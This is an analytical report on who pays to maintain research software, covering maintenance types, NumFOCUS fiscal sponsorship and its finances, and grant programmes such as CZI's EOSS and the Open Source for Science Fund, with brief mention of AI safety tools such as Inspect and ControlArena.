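# Who pays to maintain research software, and whether that money reaches AI safety tools

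## What maintaining research software involves and why it is hard to pay for

Research software is code that people write for research or use in it. It ranges from a forty-line script that draws one figure for one paper to libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers in the programming language Python and underlies much of scientific computing. Definitions differ over how much of this to include. *Toward Research Software Categories* (2024) limits the term to software created during the research process or for a research purpose, and calls the operating systems, languages and general libraries that researchers merely use "software in research". *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) also starts from purpose, but includes notebooks, configuration files and the pipelines that train AI models. The broadest definition is the most useful for questions about funding, because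 a broken component can stop a scientist's analysis whether or not it was written for research.

AI safety research studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and what harm they could do. Most of the software built for it is of four kinds. Interpretability libraries, such as TransformerLens, let a researcher read and change a model's internal computations. Evaluation frameworks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, are general-purpose tools for running tests on models and recording the results. Benchmark collections, such as Inspect Evals, bring together many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules for comparing models. Test environments, such as the simulated workplaces in ControlArena, let a model act, and even misbehave, without affecting anything outside them.

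These tools, like all research software, keep working only while somebody maintains them. This report covers who pays for maintenance in research generally, how much of that money reaches AI safety tools, and whether funders who care about AI safety pay for maintenance or only for new benchmarks.

### Kinds of maintenance

Code stops working because the things it depends on change, not because it wears out. Almost every program needs other software, called its dependencies, to run. Those depend in turn on a language, an operating system and hardware, and all of these change on their own schedules. The computational scientist Konrad Hinsen named the result "software collapse". Iacovou (2024), in *The state of the open source ecosystem*, retells Hinsen's comparison with a house in an earthquake zone. A sound house can survive any one tremor, but not a long series of them without small repairs.

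A maintainer does the repairs, and has the authority and the duty to review changes to a project and release it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Software engineering — Software life Cycle processes — Maintenance* (2024) reproduces the international standard for maintenance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764:2022, word for word. The standard defines several types of maintenance, including four long-established ones. Most of the examples below come from two Python libraries, NumPy and SciPy (a collection of numerical methods built on NumPy).

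- Corrective maintenance repairs faults that have already come to light. The NumPy 2.5.1 release fixed the library's date-and-time interface for Cython, a language for writing fast extensions to Python, so that packages built on NumPy could go on supporting versions older than 2.5.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable when its surroundings change. SciPy 1.14.1 added support for Python 3.13.
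- Perfective maintenance improves software that already works, for instance its speed, its documentation or the ease of changing it later. Version 2.5.0 of NumPy (2026) brought many improvements to static typing, the annotations that state what sort of data a function takes and returns.
- Preventive maintenance removes a hidden fault before any user meets it. In an array library this could mean noticing that a counter will overflow on arrays larger than anyone has yet loaded, and widening it in time.

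The standard also counts training and running a help desk as maintenance. For a research library, the equivalent is answering strangers' questions and reviewing the changes they submit. The volume can be large. Charles Harris's *Numpy 2.5.0 Released* lists 132 contributors and 555 pull requests (changes submitted for review) for that version. SciPy 1.14.1 had no new features, only the Python support and bug fixes, and it still took 17 people. One of them, Tyler Reddy, made 36 of the 65 recorded changes.

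### Upkeep, new features and new benchmarks

The boundaries between these kinds of maintenance are not firm. The standard has a fifth type, "additive" maintenance, for new functions, with a note that larger changes can amount to new development. Researchers also disagree about the older terms. *Towards Software Analytics* (2019) describes two traditions. In one, a new feature is perfective maintenance and moving to a new operating system is adaptive. In the other, a new feature is adaptive and restructuring the code is perfective. *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020), an account of a program for running oil pipelines efficiently, classifies restructuring as preventive maintenance, although the standard's wording fits perfective better. A promise to fund "adaptive maintenance" could therefore mean keeping a library working with a new version of Python or adding new features.

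Anyone tracing the funding has to look at the work it pays for, not just how that work is labelled. Maintaining Inspect, for example, means keeping last year's tests running after AI companies change the interfaces through which Inspect reaches their models. Adding a feature means making Inspect do something new, such as run a test in which several models work as a team. Creating a benchmark means writing new tasks and a rule for scoring them, which may not require any change to Inspect's own code. If people use the new benchmark, it has to be maintained too.

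Grant descriptions often don't separate these kinds of work, partly because developers do them together. One NumPy release, for example, improved typing, prepared for Python 3.15 and added a new feature, sorting in descending order. To pay only for the preparation, a funder would have to separate the hours developers spent on it from the rest of their work, and many funders do not try. *Overview of research software funding landscape* (Barker and Katz, 2022) observes that many funders treat maintenance, user support and new development of an established tool as one package, while some keep new development separate. The paper was written for the Research Software Alliance, an international body that promotes research software.

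Applicants have their own reason to blur the line between development and maintenance. Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise*, a 2026 brief from a non-profit research group on higher education, reports on an August 2025 workshop for people who build, use and fund research software. Participants found new projects easier to fund, and called improving existing software "boring" and therefore hard to sell. A team that needs six months of bug-fixing thus has reason to open its proposal with a new feature. When an award covers "development and maintenance", its size is only an upper limit on what was spent on maintenance.

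### How long research software lasts

Plenty of code needs no upkeep. A small analysis script does not have to outlive its one purpose, as Tsang, Allard and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do we persuade funders to support software maintenance?*, a post for Britain's Software Sustainability Institute. A speaker at the Ithaka S+R workshop compared such code to a Q-tip, which nobody reuses. Code like this belongs in an archive, where other scientists can inspect it. The same probably goes for a benchmark that every current model passes.

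Evidence is mixed on whether research software that people meant to keep is abandoned early. According to a brief from Ithaka S+R, estimates suggest that many academic open-source projects are abandoned within their first few years, because their creators have a limited understanding of what sustaining software takes. The brief gives no percentage, and a study it cites for the claim partly contradicts it. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) used language models to identify 18,247 scientific projects in public code repositories, and counted a project as abandoned if nobody had changed its code in the last six months of the data. Projects survived an average of 6.44 years over a 15-year window, with code tied to a single publication averaging 3.94 years and scientific infrastructure 7.44. Scientific projects also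 outlived comparable non-scientific ones.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Malviya Thakur and colleagues included only projects with more than 300 recorded changes, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity, which ruled out any project abandoned early. An earlier pilot study by Hasselbring and colleagues, which kept one-off repositories, found a median lifespan of 15 days in computational science. A project also needs little maintenance to count as alive. One trivial fix in half a year is enough, even if a hundred bug reports go unanswered.

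Most AI safety tools would presumably fall under computer science, which had the shortest average survival of the 13 fields, at 5.74 years. Projects with academic participation tended to survive for less time, and those with government participation for longer. These are correlations, and governments may join projects that would have lasted anyway.

### Why no single user pays

It is hard to get users to pay for a working library, despite its value to them, because open-source software is close to what economists call a public good. Nobody can stop others from using it, and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Barker and Katz include research software among the digital infrastructures with this problem, and add that as the community around a tool grows, it becomes harder to say where its support should come from.

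An illustration with invented figures shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that 500 research groups rely on one library, and that each loses 20 hours a year to breakage, at $60 an hour. The total loss is

500 × 20 × $60 = $600,000 a year.

A full-time maintainer who could prevent the breakage costs $150,000. After paying that, the groups together would save $450,000, and they would break even if the maintainer prevented only a quarter of the breakage. But each group's own loss is only $1,200 (20 × $60), so no group will spend $150,000 to prevent it.

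If the 500 groups split the bill evenly, each would pay $300 and save $1,200. But a group that keeps its $300 while the other 499 pay gets nearly the same benefit for free, because a $300 shortfall hardly changes what the maintainer can do. If enough groups reason this way, there will be no maintainer, and all 500 will keep losing their 20 hours.

The result holds for any figures where users' total loss exceeds the cost of upkeep but each user's loss is far below it. It fails when one user is very large. A company that lost $200,000 a year to the same breakage would hire the maintainer to prevent its own losses, and the research groups would benefit without paying.

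The problem is worse in practice because nobody sees the $600,000. Twenty hours scattered over a year do not appear in any budget. Participants also told Ithaka S+R that open-source maintainers rarely know who their users are, since anyone can download the code without explaining what it is for. A maintainer therefore cannot bill the 500 groups and would struggle to prove to a funder that they exist. As users multiply, maintainers run short of time because they get more questions and bug reports. One participant likened the situation to felling a forest faster than it grows, although the comparison is imperfect because downloading a library does not use it up.

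### Why project grants fit badly

The usual remedy for a public good is for a government or foundation to pay on behalf of all the users. But research funders usually pay through project grants, which cover a stated piece of work and have an end date, while software needs money for as long as people use it, if sometimes very little. Barker and Katz describe the outcome as repeated "funding cliffs", when the development money runs out and nothing replaces it. They contrast this with supercomputers, which typically have full support for a working life of five to ten years and lose it when they are no longer useful. Tsang and colleagues saw some value in short maintenance grants as a bridge from research funding to the next stage of a tool's life, but these grants are not much use if no maintenance money follows them.

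Grant panels also reward novelty, and Tsang and colleagues call maintenance the opposite of novelty. Maintenance keeps software running as its users expect. If it goes well for a year, 500 groups may use the software without noticing any change, which leaves little to put in a final report. The academics who hold the grants are also under pressure to produce new work because their careers depend on publications, so workshop participants doubted that they make ideal custodians of software.

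Once the grant ends, the postdoctoral researcher who wrote most of the code moves to another post. The researchers, the university and the funder may each have some claim to own the software, but none of them has a clear duty to fix it. A company can declare a program critical and assign somebody to it, but Ithaka S+R notes that universities have few people with the authority to do that across departments.

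Fixed terms give funders a regular occasion to stop, and Malviya Thakur and colleagues warn that funders with no overall view of the field risk supporting poor software that later collapses anyway. But an end date is a crude test of whether anyone still needs a tool. The workshop participants preferred to fund research software the way universities fund buildings and utilities, through budget lines, endowments or membership dues. Most of their ideas for support beyond a single university lacked a clear way to achieve them, according to the brief.

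Few funders paid to maintain research software at the start of the decade. In February 2022, Barker and Katz did a desk review, without surveying funders, and sorted funding programmes by the stage of a tool's life that they supported. They named 11 programmes that deliberately funded the creation of research software, as recent examples from a larger number. For maintenance and support they found "a very short list" of six, five from public or publicly backed bodies and one from a private philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The lists count programmes, not dollars, and they predate some funders, such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which started later that year.

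Even so, 11 to six almost certainly understates the gap, because most new research software is a by-product of ordinary research grants, which are on neither list. Barker and Katz cite an estimate that about a fifth of US National Science Foundation projects over 11 years, worth some $10 billion, mentioned software in their abstracts. Any of those projects could leave behind code that other people came to depend on, and its maintainers could apply to only six programmes in the world for its upkeep.

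## Fiscal sponsorship and what NumFOCUS does with a project's money

A project that wins money from one of these programmes needs a way to accept it. Most open-source libraries are maintained by a loose group of contributors, which has no bank account and cannot sign a contract. The group could found a charity, but the maintainers would then have to keep its accounts and file its tax returns. Many projects instead use fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity, known as a sponsor or host, receives and manages money on their behalf.

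NumFOCUS, a charity in Austin, Texas, is a fiscal host for scientific software projects. Its projects include NumPy and SciPy, and by 2023 it had more than 60. It gives away a little money of its own, but most of the money it handles comes from grants and donations that others have made to particular projects. A project that joins NumFOCUS therefore still has to find a funder to pay for a maintainer.

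### How a grant reaches a maintainer

Suppose a foundation is willing to pay $100,000 for a year of bug-fixing on a library that NumFOCUS sponsors. The library's developers help write the proposal, but they may not apply on their own. NumFOCUS submits the proposal, and its staff ask for at least two weeks to check the budget. If the foundation agrees, NumFOCUS signs the grant agreement, supplies the bank details and becomes liable for carrying out the grant. Ordinary donors can earmark a gift for one project under NumFOCUS's *Donation Acceptance Policy* and deduct it on their US taxes.

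NumFOCUS takes a fee and credits the rest to the project. The project has no legal existence of its own, so its "account" is an entry in the charity's books. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that when a project is legally part of its host, even the fee is an internal transfer, from a fund reserved for the project to the host's general fund.

The developers then choose somebody to do the work. That person signs a contract with NumFOCUS, and the contracting process usually takes one to three weeks. A project leader must approve the terms, and leaders who want to hire themselves need a colleague's approval. Anyone who expects to earn more than $600 in a year must have a contract, and NumFOCUS rejects invoices from people who lack one. It also refuses to sign until the project has guaranteed funding for the whole contract. This rule protects maintainers from working unpaid,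 but it stops a project from keeping someone on in the hope that a grant will be renewed.

After doing the work, the maintainer sends an invoice. QuantEcon's *NumFOCUS Invoicing*, a sponsored project's guide for its own contractors, lists 11 items that NumFOCUS checks. The grant, dates, currency and hourly rate must all match the contract, or the invoice is sent back and payment is delayed. At the end of the grant, the project writes an account of what it did, and NumFOCUS adds the financial report and submits both. Maintainers can't know in advance which bugs will appear during the year, but NumFOCUS tells projects to expect to need the funder's approval for any change of more than 10% to a budget category.

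Some of this paperwork is unavoidable because, under US tax law, a sponsor is supposed to control the money and not simply forward it. NYLPI's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020), from a group of public-interest lawyers in New York, warns that if the tax authorities decide a sponsor is a "mere conduit", donors could lose their tax deduction and a private foundation could owe tax on its grant. A sponsor that reduced its oversight too far would therefore scare off donors.

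### Who carries the liability

NumFOCUS offers two models of sponsorship. In the comprehensive model, the project becomes part of the charity, and NumFOCUS takes on all legal and fiduciary responsibility for it. For example, if a company claimed that a library's name infringed its trademark, NumFOCUS would have to handle the claim, which would give the volunteers who wrote the code some protection. In the grantor-grantee model, the project remains a separate body and NumFOCUS passes money to it as a grant. NumFOCUS must still ensure that the project spends the grant as proposed, but the project handles its own taxes and would face the trademark claim alone.

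A project gives up some independence in return for the protection of the comprehensive model. *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a 2025 guide from Northeastern University School of Law, states that the sponsor usually owns the project's assets, so they are at risk if the sponsor gets into financial difficulty. The sponsor also has the final say over what the project does. NumFOCUS describes the assets in this model as owned by the project and not by individual contributors, which is imprecise because a project that is not a legal entity cannot own anything.

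Projects can also affiliate with NumFOCUS, which is a looser tie than fiscal sponsorship. An affiliated project gets publicity and may apply for NumFOCUS's small grants, but NumFOCUS accepts no responsibility for it and normally provides no legal or financial services. In 2023 a committee reviewed 48 applications for affiliation and accepted 14.

NumFOCUS's admission rules, which would also apply to an AI safety tool, favour established community projects. A project must serve scientific research, use a standard open-source licence, and have a code of conduct and more than one contributor. Its leaders must not all belong to one institution. For full sponsorship, it also needs a public system of governance and a roadmap. General-purpose tools seldom qualify. One of NumFOCUS's examples of an unsuitable project is a package that finds a program's dependencies and shows whether anybody still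 maintains them.

### What a host charges

NumFOCUS's fee for grants is 15% of direct costs, which means everything in the budget except overhead. If $100,000 is the whole award, the direct costs *D* have to satisfy

*D* + 0.15*D* = $100,000,

so *D* is $86,957 and the fee is $13,043. At the $60 an hour assumed in the earlier example of the 500 research groups, the fee is worth about 217 hours of a maintainer's time. That is a good bargain if the developers would otherwise have spent longer than this on running a charity, which for a single grant seems likely.

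A funder can lower the fee by capping overhead below 15%, in which case NumFOCUS takes the most that the cap allows. If a funder refuses to pay any overhead, NumFOCUS budgets its staff, accounting and software costs as direct costs, at a rate equivalent to the same 15%. A foundation that bans overhead so that more money will reach programmers may therefore still pay as much for administration.

NumFOCUS's rate is at the upper end of normal. Northeastern University School of Law says US sponsors usually charge 10–15% for comprehensive sponsorship and 4–9% for the lighter model. Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that hosts free-software projects, keeps 10% from most of them. Open Source Collective, a much larger host, also charges 10%, according to Simply Secure's *Fiscal Sponsorship*. Project Jupyter, which makes notebooks for interactive computing, used to be with NumFOCUS but now runs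 its finances through the Linux Foundation, a trade association for open-source software. The Linux Foundation charges it 9% on the first $1 million of annual income and 6% above that.

| Host | Fee | Taken from $100,000 | Left for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumFOCUS | 15% of direct costs | $13,043 | $86,957 |
| Usual US range, comprehensive model | 10–15% | $10,000–15,000 | $85,000–90,000 |
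| Usual US range, grant model | 4–9% | $4,000–9,000 | $91,000–96,000 |
| Software Freedom Conservancy | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Open Source Collective | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Linux Foundation, for Jupyter | 9%, then 6% above $1 million a year | $9,000 | $91,000 |

A lower fee does not mean the work costs less. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* says that its 10% fee generally does not cover everything its staff do. NumFOCUS may be in the same position, but it cannot easily find out. Its board noted in the minutes for 8 October 2025 that staff did not track their time, which made it impossible to tell what they were working on.

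### How much money passes through NumFOCUS

NumFOCUS gives totals for "the past three years" on a page that invites institutions to become paying members. Projects received $13 million through it to develop and maintain their software and manage their communities. The charity also handled project grants worth $10.25 million, gave out $800,000 in small development grants and supplied legal help worth $109,000. NumFOCUS does not name the years, but they are probably 2022 to 2024, because the page offers sponsorship of events in 2025.

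Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because when a foundation's grant pays a maintainer, the same dollar could count both as a grant managed and as money dispersed. The charity's tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica publishes, suggest that this happens. ProPublica's *Numfocus Inc* gives total expenses of $26.8 million for 2022 to 2024. If the three streams of project money were separate, they would total $24.05 million, leaving about $2.7 million for everything else. But NumFOCUS spent $3.9 million on salaries alone over those years, and it also paid for conferences. This is not proof, since some people on the payroll may have worked directly for projects, but $13 million is the safer figure for what reached projects.

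Not all of that $13 million pays for maintenance either, since NumFOCUS includes development and community management in the total, and the public figures do not separate them. NumFOCUS's *2023 Impact Report* puts the money that projects received through the charity that year at over $5 million, or around $80,000 for each of its 60 or so projects. An even split would have paid for about half of a full-time maintainer per project at the $150,000 assumed earlier, with nothing left for new features or events. The real split is surely far from even, because the money goes to whichever projects win grants.

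Even at the full rate, the fee on those $10.25 million in grants would have brought NumFOCUS about $1.3 million over three years, a third of its wage bill. The rest has to come from sources such as corporate sponsors and events. NumFOCUS started its membership programme partly to secure "the continuation of services".

### What a small development grant buys

Of this money, NumFOCUS itself awards only the $800,000 in small development grants, which it funds with gifts from individuals and corporate sponsors. A volunteer committee chooses among proposals from sponsored and affiliated projects. In 2023 it funded 34 proposals at $5,000 to $10,000 each, for a total of $278,000.

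The largest of these grants buys about four weeks of work at $60 an hour, which is enough for a task with a clear end. The machine-learning library mlpack used one grant to rewrite its documentation and another to make its neural-network code compatible with a different library. NetworkX, which analyses networks, adopted a testing method that automatically generates many inputs to find faults nobody thought to look for. FEniCS, a package for solving equations in physics and engineering, spent its grant on travel to its own conference.

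NumFOCUS lists the titles of 31 of the 2023 grants. Judging by those titles, roughly a third went to documentation, testing, compatibility and similar upkeep, and five went to travel, workshops or conferences. Most of the others paid for new or better features. Even the upkeep grants each paid for a single improvement. None of the titles describes routine work such as reviewing other people's changes or answering bug reports, and a grant that runs out after a month could hardly pay for it.

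The programme is also easy to cut. Board members discussed halving it in an alternative budget, according to NumFOCUS's minutes for 26 February 2025. NumFOCUS restructured the programme later that year.

### How sponsorship can fail

A project with a host has handed its money, contracts and often its name to one administrator. If that administrator fails, the project can be in trouble even if its own finances are healthy. The clearest recent example from outside software is the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia, which sponsored community groups until it collapsed in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the federation had given groups inaccurate or outdated balances and let them draw cheques for money they did not have. When a new chief executive froze outgoing payments to work out where the money was, groups struggled to cover their basic costs. There was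 no sign of fraud. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* recounts that the federation had lost more than $400,000 and that some of the groups closed.

An orderly closure also harms the sponsored projects. The Open Collective Foundation, a US charity that hosted many small projects, announced that it would dissolve. The editor of The Xylom, a science news outlet it hosted, told readers in *An Update Regarding Our Fiscal Sponsor* that the outlet would have to stop taking donations in mid-March until it found another sponsor. Every monthly donation would also end automatically. A software library in the same position that paid a part-time maintainer from monthly donations would have to ask each donor to sign up again.

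Projects can also find it hard to leave a sponsor that is still operating. Educopia's *Homeward Bound*, a guide to finding a host, warns that many standard contracts leave money and intellectual property with the sponsor unless the parties agree otherwise. A software library's most important intellectual property is probably its trademark, because anyone can copy open-source code but only the trademark's owner can control the name users know.

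Control over spending can cause friction even when nobody wants to leave. Under its arrangement with the Linux Foundation, for example, Jupyter can keep a grant in a charitable fund controlled by its own elected council, where it pays the 9% rate until that fund's yearly income passes $1 million. It can also move the money into a larger common fund, which has a different governing board, and pay the lower rate sooner. Moving the money saves at most three cents on the dollar. The council cannot attach written conditions to money it moves, because these would trigger extra tax reporting, so it has to trust the other board to respect its priorities.

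### NumFOCUS in 2025 and 2026

NumFOCUS has had trouble with its own administration for some years. Matthias Bussonnier, of Project Jupyter, attended its annual summit for projects in September 2023 and left with the impression that NumFOCUS had outgrown its procedures. Staff said that methods that had worked for a small charity did not scale to more than 60 projects, each with its own habits. Their remedy at the time was a better ticketing system for projects' requests. NumFOCUS reprinted Bussonnier's account in its 2023 impact report.

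NumFOCUS changed leaders in 2025. Leah Silen, who had run the charity for more than a decade, left after a six-month transition, and NumFOCUS made its events director, Jim Weiss, the interim head. In July, the recruitment firm Perrett Laver announced that the permanent successor was Rachel Kerestes, who had previously led the advocacy group Citizens' Climate Lobby (*Rachel Kerestes appointed as Executive Director at NumFOCUS*, 2025).

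The new management soon began to audit the charity's procedures. According to the published board minutes for 12 November 2025, NumFOCUS staff were entering data by hand, in triplicate, and hardly using their accounting software. The finance director was leaving that week, and "a bunch of projects" had zero or negative balances. A negative balance means that the host has spent more on a project than the project had, so the difference has to come from somebody else's money or from reserves. The same thing happened in Philadelphia before the collapse. However, NumFOCUS found the problem itself, and planned to send projects monthly statements and ask any that were heading into debt how they would raise money.

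Part of the trouble came from accommodating projects' requests. NumFOCUS's minutes for 10 December 2025 record that staff agreed to these requests by default, and that each exception created a new process. The charity had bought many separate software licences to support these custom arrangements, and staff drafted every agreement from scratch. In NumFOCUS's minutes for 17 December 2025, the board reported "numerous gaps" in internal policies and procedures. It had hired a specialist lawyer to examine its contracting. Projects were already "pushing back" on the changes. They had reason to, since a stricter host means more forms for volunteers, but the looser system had left nobody with reliable figures.

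NumFOCUS also ran a deficit of $2.7 million in 2023 and another in 2024, when it took in $8.4 million and spent $11.1 million, according to ProPublica's data. Its net assets fell from $11.5 million at the end of 2022 to $5.7 million two years later. A charity can record a large grant as income in one year and spend it over the next two, and NumFOCUS had a surplus of $3.5 million in 2022, so some of the fall could be projects spending their grants. But some of the remaining $5.7 million probably belongs to projects too, which would leave less to absorb a loss.

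The board responded by limiting growth. According to NumFOCUS's minutes for 10 September 2025, it aimed to balance the 2026 budget and called 2026 a "working" year, without new initiatives such as "lots of new projects". It also began a strategic plan that would take about a year, with the charity's business model among the open questions. In 2026 NumFOCUS hired a chief financial and operations officer, and its board now includes the finance director of another fiscal sponsor. As of July 2026, the newest report on NumFOCUS's *Annual Reports* page was for 2024, so outsiders could not yet judge whether the finances had improved.

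In October 2026, NumFOCUS had a notice on its site that it would not consider applications from new projects until it had finished updating its financial and administrative systems. It gave no date for reopening applications.

A library that needs a host now has to look elsewhere. Open Source Collective is the obvious choice for a small library. It hosts more than 3,000 projects, and its *2024/25 Board Report and Strategic Update* puts its payments to maintainers in 2024 at $9.7 million, 20% more than the year before. That averages about $3,000 a project, far below the NumFOCUS figure, so most of its projects presumably collect small donations and don't employ anyone. Under US tax law it is a business league, not a charity, and Open Collective's *Fiscal Hosting Options* cautions that donors who may fund only charities might be unable to give through it. A library could therefore find a host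 within weeks and still be unable to accept a foundation's grant.

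## Competitive grants for maintaining scientific software

A project with a suitable host can respond to a funder's call for proposals, and reviewers choose which proposals receive grants. The best-documented grant competition for scientific software is Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS). The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, started it in 2019 and ran six rounds.

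### How an EOSS grant worked

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Essential Open Source Software for Science (Cycle 6)* (2023) sets out the rules of the final round. Applicants had from 31 August to 17 October 2023 to send a letter of intent. This short first application spared most teams from writing a long one. It contained a 500-word summary of the work, 250 words on its value to biomedical researchers, 250 words on competing tools, and a list of up to five software projects that would benefit. CZI planned to notify the chosen teams by 2 November and gave them until 5 December to write a full proposal with a budget, milestones, named staff and a plan for measuring progress.

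The earliest start date was 1 June 2024, so a maintainer who applied at the October deadline would have waited at least seven and a half months for money. NumFOCUS's rule on guaranteed funding would have prevented a project it hosts from hiring anyone in the meantime.

Grants lasted two years and were worth $100,000 to $400,000 in total. Overhead was capped at 15% of direct costs, the fee NumFOCUS charges. After that fee, the largest grant left $347,826, enough to employ one maintainer for two years at the $150,000 a year assumed earlier, with about $48,000 left over. The smallest would have paid for a little over a quarter of a maintainer's time over the same period.

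Teams could spend the money on developers, technical writers, community managers, events, cloud computing and automated testing services. A team could have proposed two years of bug-fixing, but reviewers considered how the work would attract more biomedical researchers or address needs the software did not yet meet, and new features satisfy those criteria more easily than bug fixes do.

Independent experts also judged each project's past impact, the quality of its code and community, and whether its plan was realistic. They could use figures such as citations, number of users and how long the project took to handle pull requests. That last figure could count against the projects that most needed help, since reviews are slow where nobody is paid to do them. The experts considered how much need existing funding left unmet, which may have offset this. A tool used by few people besides its creators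 had little chance. Every full proposal needed a statement on the project's efforts to increase diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

Winners had to report once a year, and CZI supplemented these reports with data from code repositories and download services. For a two-year grant, the second annual report presumably served as the final one.

### Six rounds of funding

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) offered $50,000 to $250,000 per grant in its first call, *Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS)* (2019). The third round awarded $3 million to 17 proposals, or about $176,000 each, and brought the EOSS total to $11.8 million, according to CZI's *CZI Awards $4.7 Million for Open Source Software*. The fourth call, CZI's *Essential Open Source Software for Science (Cycle 4)* (2021), added a letter-of-intent stage and offered two-year grants. CZI (2021) announced that the total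 had passed $28 million by August 2021, including $4.9 million for 14 earlier grantees to make their groups of contributors more diverse.

In the final round, CZI shared the decisions equally with two other charities, the Kavli Foundation and Wellcome. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) puts the total for all six rounds at $58 million across more than 230 software projects. CZI's totals from around 2024 are lower, at $51.8 million to $53 million, perhaps because they left out later payments.

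Spread evenly, $58 million is about $250,000 per project, enough to pay one maintainer for 20 months at the assumed rate. Some of these projects, including NumPy and SciPy, are among the most heavily used in science. The largest programme of its kind was therefore small compared with the work it was meant to support.

### What the evaluation of EOSS found

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's 2024 evaluation of the programme, *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, reports that EOSS made 193 grants totalling $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000. Those figures may cover more than the five rounds under evaluation, because CZI's article about the report, *How open source software is transforming biomedicine*, attributes the same 193 grants to six rounds.

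The evaluators asked what support projects needed, what the grants paid for, and how the money affected the funded software, the wider open-source community, the diversity of contributors and biomedical research. They surveyed grantees, tallied the outputs they reported, and counted how often scientific papers mentioned the software.

Every funded proposal led to technical work such as code changes, and almost all also produced other outputs such as documentation, training or presentations. Maintainers of mature projects generally felt able to solve technical problems themselves but wanted more help with managing their projects, recruiting contributors and planning for the future. NetworkX, for example, hired a community manager, and its team called the difference for maintainers "really striking".

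*Five years of supporting open source software* (Strasser and Hertweck, 2024) reported that 95% of survey respondents rated EOSS as very or extremely important to their project's success. The figure was 85% for supporting the project's main maintainers, 74% for uptake among biomedical researchers, and 59% for diversity and inclusion.

These answers are good evidence that grantees valued the money, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. Respondents were rating a funder they might apply to again, and even candid maintainers can only guess how their project would have fared without the grant. A popular library might have found another funder, or its volunteers might have done the most urgent repairs anyway.

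The less subjective measures have a related problem, because CZI chose projects that were already doing well. The evaluators found that a relatively high proportion of funded projects followed good development practices, but reviewers had selected for those practices. Mentions of the image-analysis program ImageJ and its variant Fiji rose from just under 10,000 in 2013 to nearly 100,000 in 2022, but EOSS began six years into that period. CZI also points out that the developers of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, used six tools that EOSS supported. Several of those tools were standard libraries long before the first grant, so their use in AlphaFold is a reason to fund such software but isn't evidence that these grants improved it.

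The programme wanted more diverse leadership, but the evaluators saw no change in the demographics of the people leading funded projects from one round to the next. This is one of the more convincing findings, because gratitude towards the funder cannot explain a disappointing result.

CZI could have learned more by following the projects that narrowly missed a grant. Suppose reviewers ranked 60 full proposals and the money ran out after the 30th. The projects ranked 25th to 30th would probably resemble those ranked 31st to 36th. If the funded group then dealt with bug reports much faster over the next two years, the grants would be the likely reason. Six projects on each side are too few for a firm answer, but several rounds together might be enough. CZI already collected suitable data from applicants and public code repositories. Some unsuccessful projects would find money elsewhere, so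 the comparison would measure the effect of winning this grant, not of having any funding.

### The Open Source for Science Fund

EOSS held no calls after October 2023. Its team moved to Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs temporary funds with specific aims, and launched the Open Source for Science Fund there in May 2026. The initial $20 million came from Wellcome and Biohub, a biomedical research organisation that Chan and Zuckerberg also back.

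The first call was for software used in the life sciences. Teams could ask for up to $250,000 over two years for a tool that serves one discipline, or up to $1 million for a library that many disciplines depend on or for joint work by related projects. In *Open Source for Science Fund* (2026), the Research Software Community of Practice at Kent welcomed the call's openness to organisations anywhere in the world, including companies. Individuals could not apply, so an unaffiliated maintainer needed a host organisation.

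On 30 November 2026 the Open Source for Science Fund announced 18 grants worth $10.1 million. According to its *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026), ten grants for single-discipline tools totalled $2.5 million, and eight for foundational libraries and joint work totalled $7.6 million. The first group averaged $250,000 per grant, the maximum for that category, and the second averaged $950,000, just below its maximum. The fund evidently preferred funding a few large plans to dividing the money among many small ones.

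The competition was severe. The fund received 423 letters of intent from teams in 33 countries, so the success rate was

18 ÷ 423 = 4.3%.

The fund describes the 18 grants as "about 10% of the full application pool". This makes sense if the pool is the teams that the fund invited to write full proposals, since 18 is only about 4% of the 423 applicants. There would then have been about 180 invited teams (18 ÷ 0.10), though the fund has not published the number and rounding would allow anything from about 170 to 190.

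On this reading, around four in ten teams got through the first stage, and one in ten of those won a grant. The relevant success rate is 4% for a maintainer deciding whether to write a letter of intent and 10% for one who has already been invited to the second stage. The fund says it could not support many strong proposals within its budget and is looking for other funders for some of them.

So far, the new fund is also paying out less than EOSS did, with about $5 million a year in its first round compared with EOSS's average of nearly $10 million a year over six years.

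### How much of the new money is for upkeep

EOSS invited proposals for "maintenance, growth, development, and community engagement". The new fund's call put more weight on AI. ResearchConnect's summary for applicants, *Open Source for the Life Sciences (OS4LS)*, lists priorities including preparing data for training models, faster performance on specialised hardware, and standards and benchmarks that help AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) use scientific tools. Reviewers also scored each proposal on its importance for data-intensive and AI-driven research.

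The fund sorts the winners' work under four aims and names 19 pieces of software, some more than once. Ten, including scikit-learn, Galaxy and Fiji, appear under the aim of letting scientists direct their tools in plain language through AI agents. Seven appear under making biological data easier to use for computing and AI, three under making shared libraries faster and "AI-ready", and six under bringing specialist methods to more scientists. Some of the work includes upkeep, particularly updating shared libraries for current hardware, but upkeep is not one of the four aims.

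The team behind MDAnalysis, a library for analysing simulations of molecules, will receive $250,000 over two years and hire an engineer to rework three parts of the library (MDAnalysis, 2026).

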